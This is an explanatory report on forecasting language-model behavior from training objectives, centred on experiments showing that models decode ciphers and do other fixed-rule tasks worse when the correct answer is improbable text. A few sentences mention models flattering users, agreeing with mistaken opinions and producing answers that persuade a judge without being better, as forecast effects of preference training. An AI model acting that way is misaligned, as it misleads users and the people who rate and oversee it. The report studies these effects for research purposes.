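# Language model behaviors correctly predicted from the training objective

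## Two training objectives and how to predict behavior from them

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of Internet text. From this, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that the models would do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even when a fixed rule determines it. They then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when the message was improbable.

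A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Its behavior depends on billions of numerical parameters, which an automatic procedure adjusts in small steps to improve a measurable quantity called the training objective. Developers choose the objective and can write it down as a formula, but they know far less about what the finished parameters do. An objective-based prediction is a forecast of a model's behavior made from its training objective, without examining its internals. Researchers have made such predictions, with mixed success, about how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the facts that models invent, their tendency to flatter users, and answers that persuade a judge without being any better.

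Most chatbots are trained with at least two objectives. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and much of it usually pushes the model toward answers that people prefer.

### Next-token prediction and log loss

Models process text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. During pretraining, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, a good model that receives "I wrote a" assigns a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle" or "the". The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the same input would give the token that actually came next a somewhat higher probability. It does this at every position in every passage.

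Training adjusts the model to reduce log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text begins "The dog" and continues "chased the cat", with each word a single token.

| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| chased | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| cat | 0.2 | 1.61 |

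The average loss over the three words is about 1.5. If the model had given "cat" a probability of 0.4, the average would have dropped to about 1.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. An average of about 1.5 gives a perplexity of about 4.6, roughly as if the model were choosing among four or five equally likely words at each step.

A model minimizes its average log loss by giving each token a probability equal to how often that token actually comes next, which matters for several later cases. Suppose "cat" comes next one time in five, and we count only whether the next word is "cat". A model that always gives it a probability of 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. Raising that probability to 0.5 increases the loss to 0.69, and lowering it to 0.05 increases the loss to 0.64. Confident mistakes increase the loss most, because the loss on a token grows without limit as the probability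 given to it approaches zero.

The formula compares the model's predictions with what somebody wrote, not with what is true or useful, so a common falsehood can be an excellent prediction. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the measure concerns next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, although the two have tracked each other surprisingly well. One reason is that the training text contains so many tasks. Predicting what follows "In summary" gives a model practice at summarizing, and predicting what follows "17 + 34 =" gives it practice at arithmetic. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most modern AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

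The value of the loss predicts a model's behavior only coarsely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is much harder to predict which abilities will appear at which loss. When OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted where on that scale any given capability would appear (quoted by the blogger thezvi, 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecast about ciphers or flattery therefore has to come from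 an argument about what sort of behavior lowers the loss, rather than from a loss curve alone.

### Preference training

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same log loss to example answers. The objective is still imitation, so the model learns to produce text like the examples.

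Preference training changes the objective. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* details the classic procedure, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score how much people would like an answer. The language model then answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, whose weight developers choose, reduces the score by more as the language model's probabilities drift further from those it had at the start of this stage.

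The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. The reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so a language model optimized strongly for its score can produce text that it rates highly and people would not. The penalty limits this problem by keeping the language model close to its starting point. Preference training therefore builds on the base model's habits, which remain unless the reward favors changing them.

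OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the recipe, used little data by later standards. Lambert reports around 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In this report, "preference training" includes both.

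Log loss scores each token against a real text, while the reward normally applies to the whole answer and involves no reference text. An answer scores high when the reward model estimates that raters would approve of it. Accuracy helps to the extent that the raters comparing answers can recognize it and care about it. One would therefore expect training on log loss to produce behavior that follows the statistics of text, and training on the reward to produce behavior that follows the raters' preferences, including their mistakes.

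Newer models add another objective, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gives points for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples, a million preference pairs and roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Lambert writes that by 2026 leading models were going through many rounds of post-training, and that the computing power used for reinforcement learning had grown rapidly. Anyone who predicts a current chatbot's behavior from its training objective therefore has to specify which objective they mean.

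### The teleological approach

McCoy and colleagues call their method of prediction the teleological approach, after *telos*, the Greek word for goal. They describe the problem that shaped a system, work out what pressures the problem puts on any system that has to solve it, and use those pressures to predict where the system will do well and where badly. Following the psychologist John Anderson's 1990 work on the rational analysis of cognitive systems, they describe the problem by the system's goal, the environment in which it pursues that goal, and its computational limits. For a language model, these are the training task (next-word prediction), the training data (Internet text) and the architecture (a Transformer neural network).

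The 2023 paper illustrates the idea with birds. Some species bury seeds and dig them up months later, which is much easier for a bird that remembers where the seeds are. From this alone, without examining a bird's brain, a biologist would expect species that live off buried seeds to have better spatial memory than relatives that don't. Balda and Kamil tested this in 1989 and found that Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, did better on spatial memory tasks than scrub jays, which depend far less on stored food.

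A neural network learns statistics that depend on its task and training data. A language model is trained to predict the next word in Internet text, so it learns how words follow one another there. When it is at all unsure of an answer, it should therefore lean toward text that is common on the Internet, and it should make more mistakes when the right answer is uncommon text. The output probability of a correct answer is its likelihood as a piece of text, regardless of the question. Output probability naturally matters when the task is to guess the next word. The bolder prediction was that it would also matter in tasks such as reversing a list, where a rule fixes the answer and frequency should be irrelevant.

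This kind of trouble arises when a system develops to solve one problem and people use it for another. McCoy and colleagues compare it to human back pain. The mammalian body plan evolved for life on four legs, so standing upright strains the spine in ways that are hard to understand by considering only how humans walk now.

They predict that X is harder than Y for a language model, not that a model cannot do X. The claim still holds if a later model is better at both, as long as a gap remains, but it can't be tested on a model that gets everything right on both. They therefore picked tasks on which the models at the time made a fair number of errors.

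The approach goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that one can study an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how they are physically built. Marr used a cash register as an example. Anyone who understands addition can predict that the order in which the cashier rings up the goods will not change the total, whatever gears or chips are inside.

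*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the computational level of analysis suits AI systems unusually well. Psychologists have to guess what problem the human mind evolved to solve, but the developers of a language model specify its training objective themselves. That objective may be the only part of the system that anyone understands properly, so it is a sensible place to start.

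This level of analysis does not specify how a model works internally. McCoy and colleagues derive their predictions from a formula that combines how well an answer fits the question with how probable the answer is in general, but they note in a footnote that they do not claim a model computes either quantity. They claim only that its behavior should look as if it did. The training data also matters, not just the loss function. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) attributes part of what today's networks can do to their training on language, computer code and mathematics. A network trained with the same log loss on temperature readings alone could not decode a cipher.

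McCoy and colleagues warn that teleological explanations can be incomplete or misleading, as they have been in biology, and do not expect to explain every property of a model this way. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic. They write that we tend to assume we know what problem a model is solving because we specified it, yet models keep showing capabilities and behaviors that nobody managed to predict from objective, data and architecture. Their examples are mostly abilities: symbolic reasoning, tracking what other people believe, and deception. McCoy and colleagues predicted the pattern of errors on tasks a model can partly do. Both views can be right, and I expect the training objective to be more useful for predicting a model's errors than the abilities it will eventually gain.

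McCoy and colleagues analyzed only the next-word prediction objective because they conjectured that pretraining, the longer phase of training, does more to shape a model. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is less secure now that reinforcement learning uses much more computing power. thezvi interprets OpenAI's published losses as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training.

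### Mechanism, design and belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work out its behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. The design stance is to assume it will do what it was designed to do, often without looking inside it. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

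Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* illustrates the difference between the first two with a clockwork clock. Someone who knew enough physics could calculate from the state of its parts that it will show five o'clock in fifteen minutes, but someone who knows it is a clock can predict this at once.

Predicting behavior by tracing the computations inside a network is closest to the physical stance, although it deals with artificial neurons rather than atoms. Predicting behavior from the training objective is closest to the design stance. The design stance assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended, as when a clock shows the time, whereas an objective-based forecast covers whatever the training favors, including side effects. GPT-4's developers chose its objective, but nobody intended the model to be bad at decoding improbable messages, so a forecast based on their intentions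 would have missed this weakness.

Three researchers might predict, for different reasons, that a chatbot will agree with a user's mistaken opinion. One might find components in the network that respond to the user's stated view and raise the probability of agreement. Another might argue that people comparing answers tend to pick the agreeable one, so training made agreement more likely. A third might say that the chatbot wants to be liked. Because all three predict the same behavior, the behavior alone cannot show that the chatbot's goal is to be liked.

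### Four questions to ask of a successful prediction

A correct prediction can be strong evidence or nearly worthless, depending on how it came about. Four questions help to tell which:

1. Did the prediction come first?
2. What else did it assume?
3. Would a rival account predict the same?
4. Does the behavior change when the objective does?

Whether the prediction came before the result matters most, because it is easy to invent an explanation from a training objective afterward. If GPT-4 had decoded improbable messages just as well as probable ones, the training objective could have been used to explain that too. One could have argued that the best possible predictor of the text after a cipher and the words "this decodes to" applies the cipher's rule exactly, so next-word prediction favors learning the rule, and once a model has the rule, the probability of the message makes no difference.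 This argument also starts from log loss and sounds about as good as the one that turned out to be right. A forecaster has to choose between the two before knowing the result, and so risks being wrong.

A result can support a theory equally well whether it was known before or after the prediction, provided that the theory really implied it. This is hard to judge when the argument runs from a training objective to a behavior, because many steps are open to interpretation and someone who knows the result tends to choose the interpretations that lead to it. The 2023 paper presented its hypotheses and its results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, so readers have to trust that the hypotheses came first. The journal version, McCoy, Yao and colleagues' *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added tests of Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, for which the predictions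 were already in print.

An objective almost never implies a behavior without further assumptions. The forecast about output probability assumes that the model has learned the task imperfectly, since a model with no uncertainty about the right answer would not favor common outputs. The forecast that preference training will produce flattery assumes that people like flattery, and judges who disliked it would push a model the other way. When such a forecast succeeds, it supports all of its assumptions together, and when it fails, any of them may be wrong. If a forecast needs a dozen special assumptions, we learn little about the objective from testing it.

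A correct prediction is weaker evidence for the role of a specific training objective when other accounts predict the same behavior. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to the probability of word sequences would likely arise in any system that models the distribution of text, and that better performance on common tasks would likely arise in any system that learns statistically. Humans also read probable sentences more easily and sometimes do better on a task they have practiced than on a similar new one. The cipher result therefore fits a broader view about statistical learning as well as it fits the view that next-word prediction shaped GPT-4.

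The surest way to separate competing explanations of a behavior is to change the objective and see whether the behavior changes too. Comparing nutcrackers with scrub jays comes close to a natural experiment of this kind, but the two species differ in much besides their use of stored seeds. Researchers can control the comparison better with language models by starting two training runs from the same base model, rewarding different things, and holding the rest fixed. Comparing a base model with the chatbot made from it is cheaper and more common, but it gives weaker evidence because post-training changes the data as well as the objective. If the behavior stays the same when the reward changes, it probably comes from something else, perhaps the pretraining text.

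## Accuracy on ciphers and other fixed-rule tasks

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode a message, the reader moves every letter back by the same number of places. The best-known version online is rot-13, short for "rotate by 13", which uses a shift of 13. Puzzle forum members write hints in it so that nobody reads one by accident.

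The rule works the same way for every shift and every message. Someone who has decoded one rot-13 message presumably knows the rule, and should be able to decode any other message, or one with a shift of 12. McCoy and colleagues predicted that the accuracy of language models would be much less even. They expected three effects, even on tasks where a rule fixes the answer:

1. Models do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. The task probability is the chance that a random sample of text illustrates the task.
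2. Models do better when the correct answer has a high output probability.
3. Models sometimes do better when the text they receive is probable, but this input probability matters less than output probability.

### Why probability matters when only one answer is right

The argument for the output effect uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a model has received some text, the input, and has to find the most probable continuation, the output. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate:

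P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate has the largest product of P(input | output) and P(output). P(input | output) is the likelihood. For a cipher, it is the probability of seeing this coded text if the candidate were the real message. P(output) is the prior, or output probability.

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the prior would make no difference. Only one message could have produced the coded text, so every other message would have a likelihood of zero, and zero times any prior is still zero. But a model learns the cipher from a limited number of examples, so its estimates are unlikely to be perfect. Some wrong messages then have a likelihood slightly above zero, and a large enough prior can make one of them more probable than the correct message.

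Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Candidate | Likelihood | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decoding | 0.90 | 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Wrong decoding | 0.05 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

Based on the cipher alone, the right decoding is 18 times more likely than the wrong one. But the wrong one is a hundred times more probable as a piece of English, so it is favored overall by about 5.6 to 1. For a message where those English probabilities are reversed, the right decoding is favored by 1,800 to 1, even though the model has learned the cipher equally well in both cases.

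More training on the cipher would also help. If the likelihood of the wrong decoding fell from 0.05 to 0.0005, the right one would be 18 times as probable as the wrong one, even with the original, unfavorable priors. In their journal version, McCoy and colleagues use the same reasoning to derive the task effect. A model trained on few examples of a task has noisier estimates of the likelihood, so it makes more mistakes.

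Improbable inputs should also reduce accuracy, because a model has had less training on rare strings. This effect should appear less often, since neural networks usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones. It should be strongest when the answer depends on something the model could only have learned from that particular input.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured a related kind of prior in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string contains no message, so all 26 possible answers are equally good, and any steady preference must come from the model. All three models had clear preferences. Google's two Gemma 3 models favored a few shifts, particularly low ones, while Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely.

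Cheng and colleagues suggest that the strongest preference, found in the larger Gemma model, might reflect the shift of 3 that Julius Caesar used. This is a prior over shifts rather than messages, and it only loosely matches how often each shift appears in text, where 13 is by far the most common. It still shows that a model can favor certain answers when the question gives no reason to.

### Design of the experiments

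McCoy and colleagues used eleven tasks:

- decoding or encoding a shift cipher
- translating to or from Pig Latin
- reversing the order of words
- swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it
- forming acronyms
- counting
- sorting
- applying a linear function
- multiplying three-digit numbers
- using a cipher based on a keyboard's layout
- giving the birthdays of public figures

Most of these tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well whatever the words or numbers are.

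The cipher prompts gave the shift and one short worked example. Most comparisons used 100 examples in each condition. A decoded sentence counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly.

To vary output probability, the researchers built three sets of 100 sentences. The probable sentences came from Global Voices, an online news service. McCoy and colleagues downloaded its 50 newest articles on June 16, 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them, and picked sentences in which GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, found no word very surprising. For the medium set, they used another language model, RoBERTa, to replace words with unlikely ones of the same length, and checked by hand that the result was still grammatical. For the improbable set, they shuffled the words of the medium sentences, leaving the first and last in place. One sentence went through these stages:

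- Are they now building a bridge of their own?
- Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?
- Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?

Sentences in each of the three sets average 98.7 characters and 19.7 tokens, and their rot-13 versions are about equally improbable as text. But GPT-2 gave the original sentences average log probabilities of −58 in the probable set, −86 in the medium set and −145 in the shuffled set. If these are natural logarithms, a typical sentence in the probable set is about 10³⁷ times as probable as a typical shuffled one, compared with 100 times in the invented example.

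Models read tokens rather than letters, so a model might do poorly on a cipher only because it does not know how its tokens are spelled. To rule this out, the researchers asked the models to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% of them correctly, and GPT-4 spelled 99.9%.

The preprint covers the June 2023 versions of those two models. The journal version adds Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers also tested the smaller OLMo and Llama 2, but these scored 0% on most tasks, so their results could not show a trend. All of these models are several generations old, and their scores don't indicate what current models can do.

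### Probable and improbable answers

GPT-4 did better on probable answers in all five of these tasks:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing word order | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Forming acronyms | 76% | 67% |

The journal version repeats the preprint's figures for rot-13, reversal and article swapping. It also reports tests of all five models on all five tasks. McCoy and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of output probability in 23 of the 25 combinations, after allowing for factors such as sentence length. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on the cipher, where it got everything wrong, and Claude 3 on acronyms.

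The article-swapping figures alone don't show whether the probability of the input or of the output matters more, because the two contain the same words in nearly the same order, so one is improbable whenever the other is. In a follow-up, the researchers had GPT-4 swap articles in both directions, starting from either normal or scrambled sentences. It scored 62% and 83% when the answer was a normal sentence and 57% and 5% when the answer was scrambled. This suggests that the output's probability matters more, although the gap between 57% and 5% must have some other cause.

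Counting showed the same pattern. When GPT-4 counted the words in a list, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in Internet text (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with the size of the number (0.70). A further test separated the two factors by comparing twelve numbers that are at least twice as common as their neighbors, such as 30, 75 and 100, with the two numbers on either side of each. The models were much more accurate when the correct answer was one of the common numbers, even though the average size was the same.

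The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores, because the Bayesian argument predicts that a model's wrong answers will look like the right answer but be more probable. To test this, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each probable sentence to an unlikely word that differed by only a letter or two, so that a bridge "of their own" became a bridge "of their owl", and then encoded the sentences in rot-13. When decoding them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the original sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4, for example, changed "owl" back to "own" and "otters" to "others".

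On rot-10, a shift GPT-4 had barely learned, its answers had little to do with the input. They were on average 68 single-letter edits away from the correct text, compared with 3.4 on rot-13, and many were famous quotations. It decoded one sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. When a model has learned almost nothing about the likelihood, every message fits the input about equally well, so the formula predicts that the answer will depend mostly on the prior.

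Output probability does not explain every mistake. When decoding rot-2, GPT-4 several times wrote words about codes that were not in the message, such as "decryption" where the answer was "decision". "Decryption" is the rarer word, so a preference for probable text should have favored "decision". The researchers attribute these errors to the prompt's mention of ciphers, which they say made related words more likely. That also fits a system trained to continue text, but it is a separate effect and was not one of their three listed predictions.

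An ordinary test would probably have missed the effect of output probability, because the natural way to test decoding is to encode sentences from a newspaper or a book, and nearly all of those are probable. Asking the model would not have helped either. The researchers took fifteen questions that GPT-4's chat version had answered wrong, from three of the hard tasks, and asked it to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 10, and it rated all of them 1.

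### Common and rare tasks

To test task probability, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that require nearly the same work but differ in how often they appear online. They estimated the frequencies from two large public collections of text, C4 and the Pile, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. GPT-4's scores were:

| Common task | Score | Rarer task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
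| Decode rot-13 | 51% | Decode rot-2 | 2% |
| Write the most common variant of Pig Latin | 42% | Write a rare variant | 23% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | Apply a similar arbitrary function | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

Rot-13 is about 60 times as common in Internet text as rot-2. Rot-2 should be at least as easy, because it takes less counting. GPT-4 scored 82% on rot-1 and 76% on rot-3 but only 2% on rot-2, which is hard to explain by difficulty. Rot-1 and rot-3 are also common, rot-1 as the simplest example of a cipher and rot-3 because Caesar used it. GPT-4 scored below 3% on all 22 shifts other than rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13.

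The journal version's main comparison is between rot-13 and rot-12 instead of rot-13 and rot-2. This is fairer because rot-13 and rot-12 need almost the same amount of counting, though rot-13 is over 100 times as common. It also favors the hypothesis more. When GPT-4 worked through the letters one at a time before answering, its accuracy on rot-13 was no longer statistically significantly higher than on rot-2, but it was still significantly higher than on rot-12.

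In the journal version, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all did significantly better on rot-13 than on rot-12. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned something closer to the general rule, although it was still most accurate on rot-13.

The linear functions are a useful check because the researchers could separate the effect of the task from the effect of the answer. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, while the arbitrary function multiplies by 7/5 and adds 31. GPT-4 scored 33% on the conversion and 0% on the arbitrary function. Given the same inputs, the two functions produce different answers, so the gap might have come from differences in how probable those answers were. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran the test again with inputs chosen so that both functions led to the same answers. GPT-4 then scored 44% on the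 conversion and 0% on the arbitrary function, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%.

The models may have memorized pairs of temperatures rather than learned the conversion as a formula. The researchers tried to rule this out by using inputs above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which excludes 99.8% of the conversions they found in a sample of Internet text. Even on these inputs, both models did better when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. But they also did better when the prompt began with a sentence that added no information, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from recognizing the conversion.

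Pig Latin is a children's word game that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Players differ on words that start with a vowel, so "and" may become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". McCoy and colleagues found 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these variants, respectively, in the Pile. GPT-4's accuracy in writing Pig Latin followed the same order, falling from 42% to 23%. Its accuracy in translating back into English did not vary significantly with the variant, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

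Sorting included a case where the hypothesis predicts no difference. Ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often for numbers, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, at 82% and 80%. For words, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as its reverse, and GPT-4 was less accurate in reverse. The result for numbers suggests that this gap doesn't arise simply because reverse order is harder.

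### Probable and improbable inputs

Input probability had the weakest effect, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% right for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. Input probability had no significant effect on reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. In the counting tests, two of the four comparisons showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

McCoy and colleagues chose birthdays as the exception because no rule leads from a name to a date of birth. A model can give the date only if it learned it from text about that person. GPT-4 got 99% right for the people mentioned most often online and 23% for those mentioned least, although both groups had the same birth dates.

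The researchers also used rot-13 to compare the influence of inputs and outputs. Because 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters, encoding and decoding are the same operation, but decoding turns nonsense into English and encoding does the reverse. GPT-4 scored 51% on decoding and 21% on encoding, which they took as evidence that an improbable output lowers accuracy more than an improbable input.

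Output length could also explain these figures. A sentence takes about 46 tokens in rot-13 and about 20 in English, so encoding gives a model more than twice as many chances to make a mistake. If GPT-4 were equally likely to get each token right in both directions, its score of 51% on decoding would imply about 20% on encoding, which is almost exactly what it scored. The same calculation for GPT-3.5, which scored 21% on decoding, gives 2.5%, and it scored 2%. Reversing word order is better evidence, because the output is about 20 tokens either way. GPT-4 scored 97% when the answer was a normal sentence and 86% when it was reversed, and GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 46%.

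### Harder, not impossible

McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and did not look for the best score a model could reach, because they claim only that some tasks are harder than others. GPT-4 decoded better when it wrote out its steps, and a version that could run code did much better in informal trials. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested automatically generated instructions and found that they helped most on the less common shifts, perhaps because the instructions explain what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet.

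The researchers also argue that any setting with the predicted gap supports their claim, even if the gap disappears in other settings because the models get everything right. This is reasonable for a claim about relative difficulty, but it makes the claim hard to refute. A model that made many mistakes, equally often on probable and improbable answers, would be clear evidence against it. Gemini 1.0 scored zero on the cipher, so its result isn't evidence for or against the claim.

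They made one prediction about absolute performance. They expected models to struggle with the keyboard cipher, which replaces each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard, because the models had learned only from text and never used a keyboard. GPT-4 scored 0%, even when the prompt led it through the steps, and 12% when the prompt listed the replacement for every letter. Such predictions go out of date faster, since a better model can prove them wrong even if its training objective is the same.

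### How much the results support the objective-based account

The evidence is mixed on the four questions from the previous section. The three models added in the journal version are still the best evidence that the predictions came before the results, but the argument changed between versions. The preprint explained the task effect simply by the amount of practice, and the derivation of all three effects from noisy likelihoods appeared only in the journal version, after the first results. The argument also predicts the direction of the effects but not their size, so it gives no reason to expect that low output probability would lower GPT-4's accuracy by 81 points on article swapping and 9 on acronyms.

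Besides imperfect learning, the forecasts depend on the assumptions that GPT-2's probabilities approximate those of other models and that public text collections resemble the secret training data. Contrary to the forecasts, GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents, with more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts. That may be right, but unknown differences in training data could explain away almost any mismatch between frequency and accuracy.

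A skeptic could also say that any learner does better with familiar material, whatever its objective. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) provide good evidence that familiarity matters. They gave models familiar tasks with one assumption changed, such as running Python code as if its lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0. The models did substantially worse on the changed versions, although usually better than chance. Familiarity explains the differences in performance between common and rare tasks as well as next-word prediction does, and it also explains the birthday results.

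Differences in practice explain the effect of output probability less well. In the decoding test, the task stayed the same, the sentences were new, and the coded texts were about equally improbable, yet accuracy rose with output probability across the three sets of sentences. More practice with the coded forms of common words wouldn't explain why accuracy was higher on the medium sentences than on the shuffled ones, which contain the same words. A lack of practice would lead to more mistakes, but it doesn't explain why the mistakes would make the sentence more probable, as when a model turns "owl" into "own".

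These results support the broader claim that the models learned which text is probable and relied on that when uncertain, whatever objective they were trained on. People do something similar. In a 2013 study by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks as the models, but they expect that people would also correct "owl" to "own" and would be better than the models at ignoring probability when a task calls for it.

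The main comparisons also did not vary the training objective. Every model in them was a chatbot that had gone through post-training, so the effects evidently persisted after it, but without the matching base models we can't tell whether post-training weakened them. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason before answering, offers a partial test. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

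## The same effects in models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1 differs from GPT-4 in two ways that could weaken the effects of probability. It writes a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem before the answer, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make those chains lead to correct answers. GPT-4 also writes out its steps when prompted to, so researchers can separate the effect of writing out steps from that of the new training objective.

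### Writing out the steps

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode single words encoded with a shift cipher, using every shift from 1 to 25. Every word had seven letters and two GPT-4 tokens, so differences in length or tokenization could not affect the results. They used GPT-2 to sort the words into five groups by probability. The most probable group includes "mariner" and "paywall", and the least probable consists of strings such as "xcbrouw". The main prompt included an example decoded one letter per line and asked the model to do the same.

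Without the steps, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. With them it averaged 32%. Prabhakar and colleagues wanted to know what kind of process would be right only a third of the time on such a simple rule, and they worked out the pattern that each candidate would produce:

| Process | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning (applying the rule exactly) | 100% on every shift and every word |
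| Noisy reasoning (each small step may go wrong) | Lower when a shift needs more steps |
| Memorization | Higher on shifts that are common online |
| Probabilistic reasoning | Higher on probable words |

A model can undo a shift of 25 by moving each letter back 25 places or forward one. If it takes the shorter route, a shift of k needs min(k, 26 − k) steps, which is largest when k is 13. Noisy reasoning should therefore be least accurate at a shift of 13, while memorization should be most accurate there because rot-13 is the most common cipher online.

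GPT-4 showed three of the four patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered as the shift approached 25. Accuracy was also much higher for probable words. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer while the others stay fixed. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the model is:

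log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × input log probability + b₂ × output log probability + b₃ × shift frequency + b₄ × k + b₅ × min(k, 26 − k)

Every factor except the input's probability had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). With 12,500 answers in the test, even a small effect could have reached significance, so the accuracy figures are a better guide to the size of each effect.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the same task used numbers instead of letters, which shows that it could do the arithmetic. The prompt for numbers also spelled out the calculation, but this can't fully explain the higher accuracy. When the prompt for letters spelled out the same calculation, GPT-4 improved but still did best at 13.

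The most informative result comes from comparing the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with the word it then gave as its answer. These figures, out of 100 words each, follow from Prabhakar and colleagues' counts:

| Shift | Words | Letters in the steps all correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Most probable | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | Least probable | 21 | 8 |
| 13 | Most probable | 16 | 70 |
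| 13 | Least probable | 16 | 26 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote the correct letters equally often for both groups, so the whole 44-point gap arose when it turned the letters into a word. If the steps give S, T, A, Z, a model that favors probable text may answer "STAY", which corrects the answer if the Z was a mistake but introduces an error if "STAZ" was right. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 got all the letters right for 21 of the improbable words but still gave the wrong answer for 14 of those 21.

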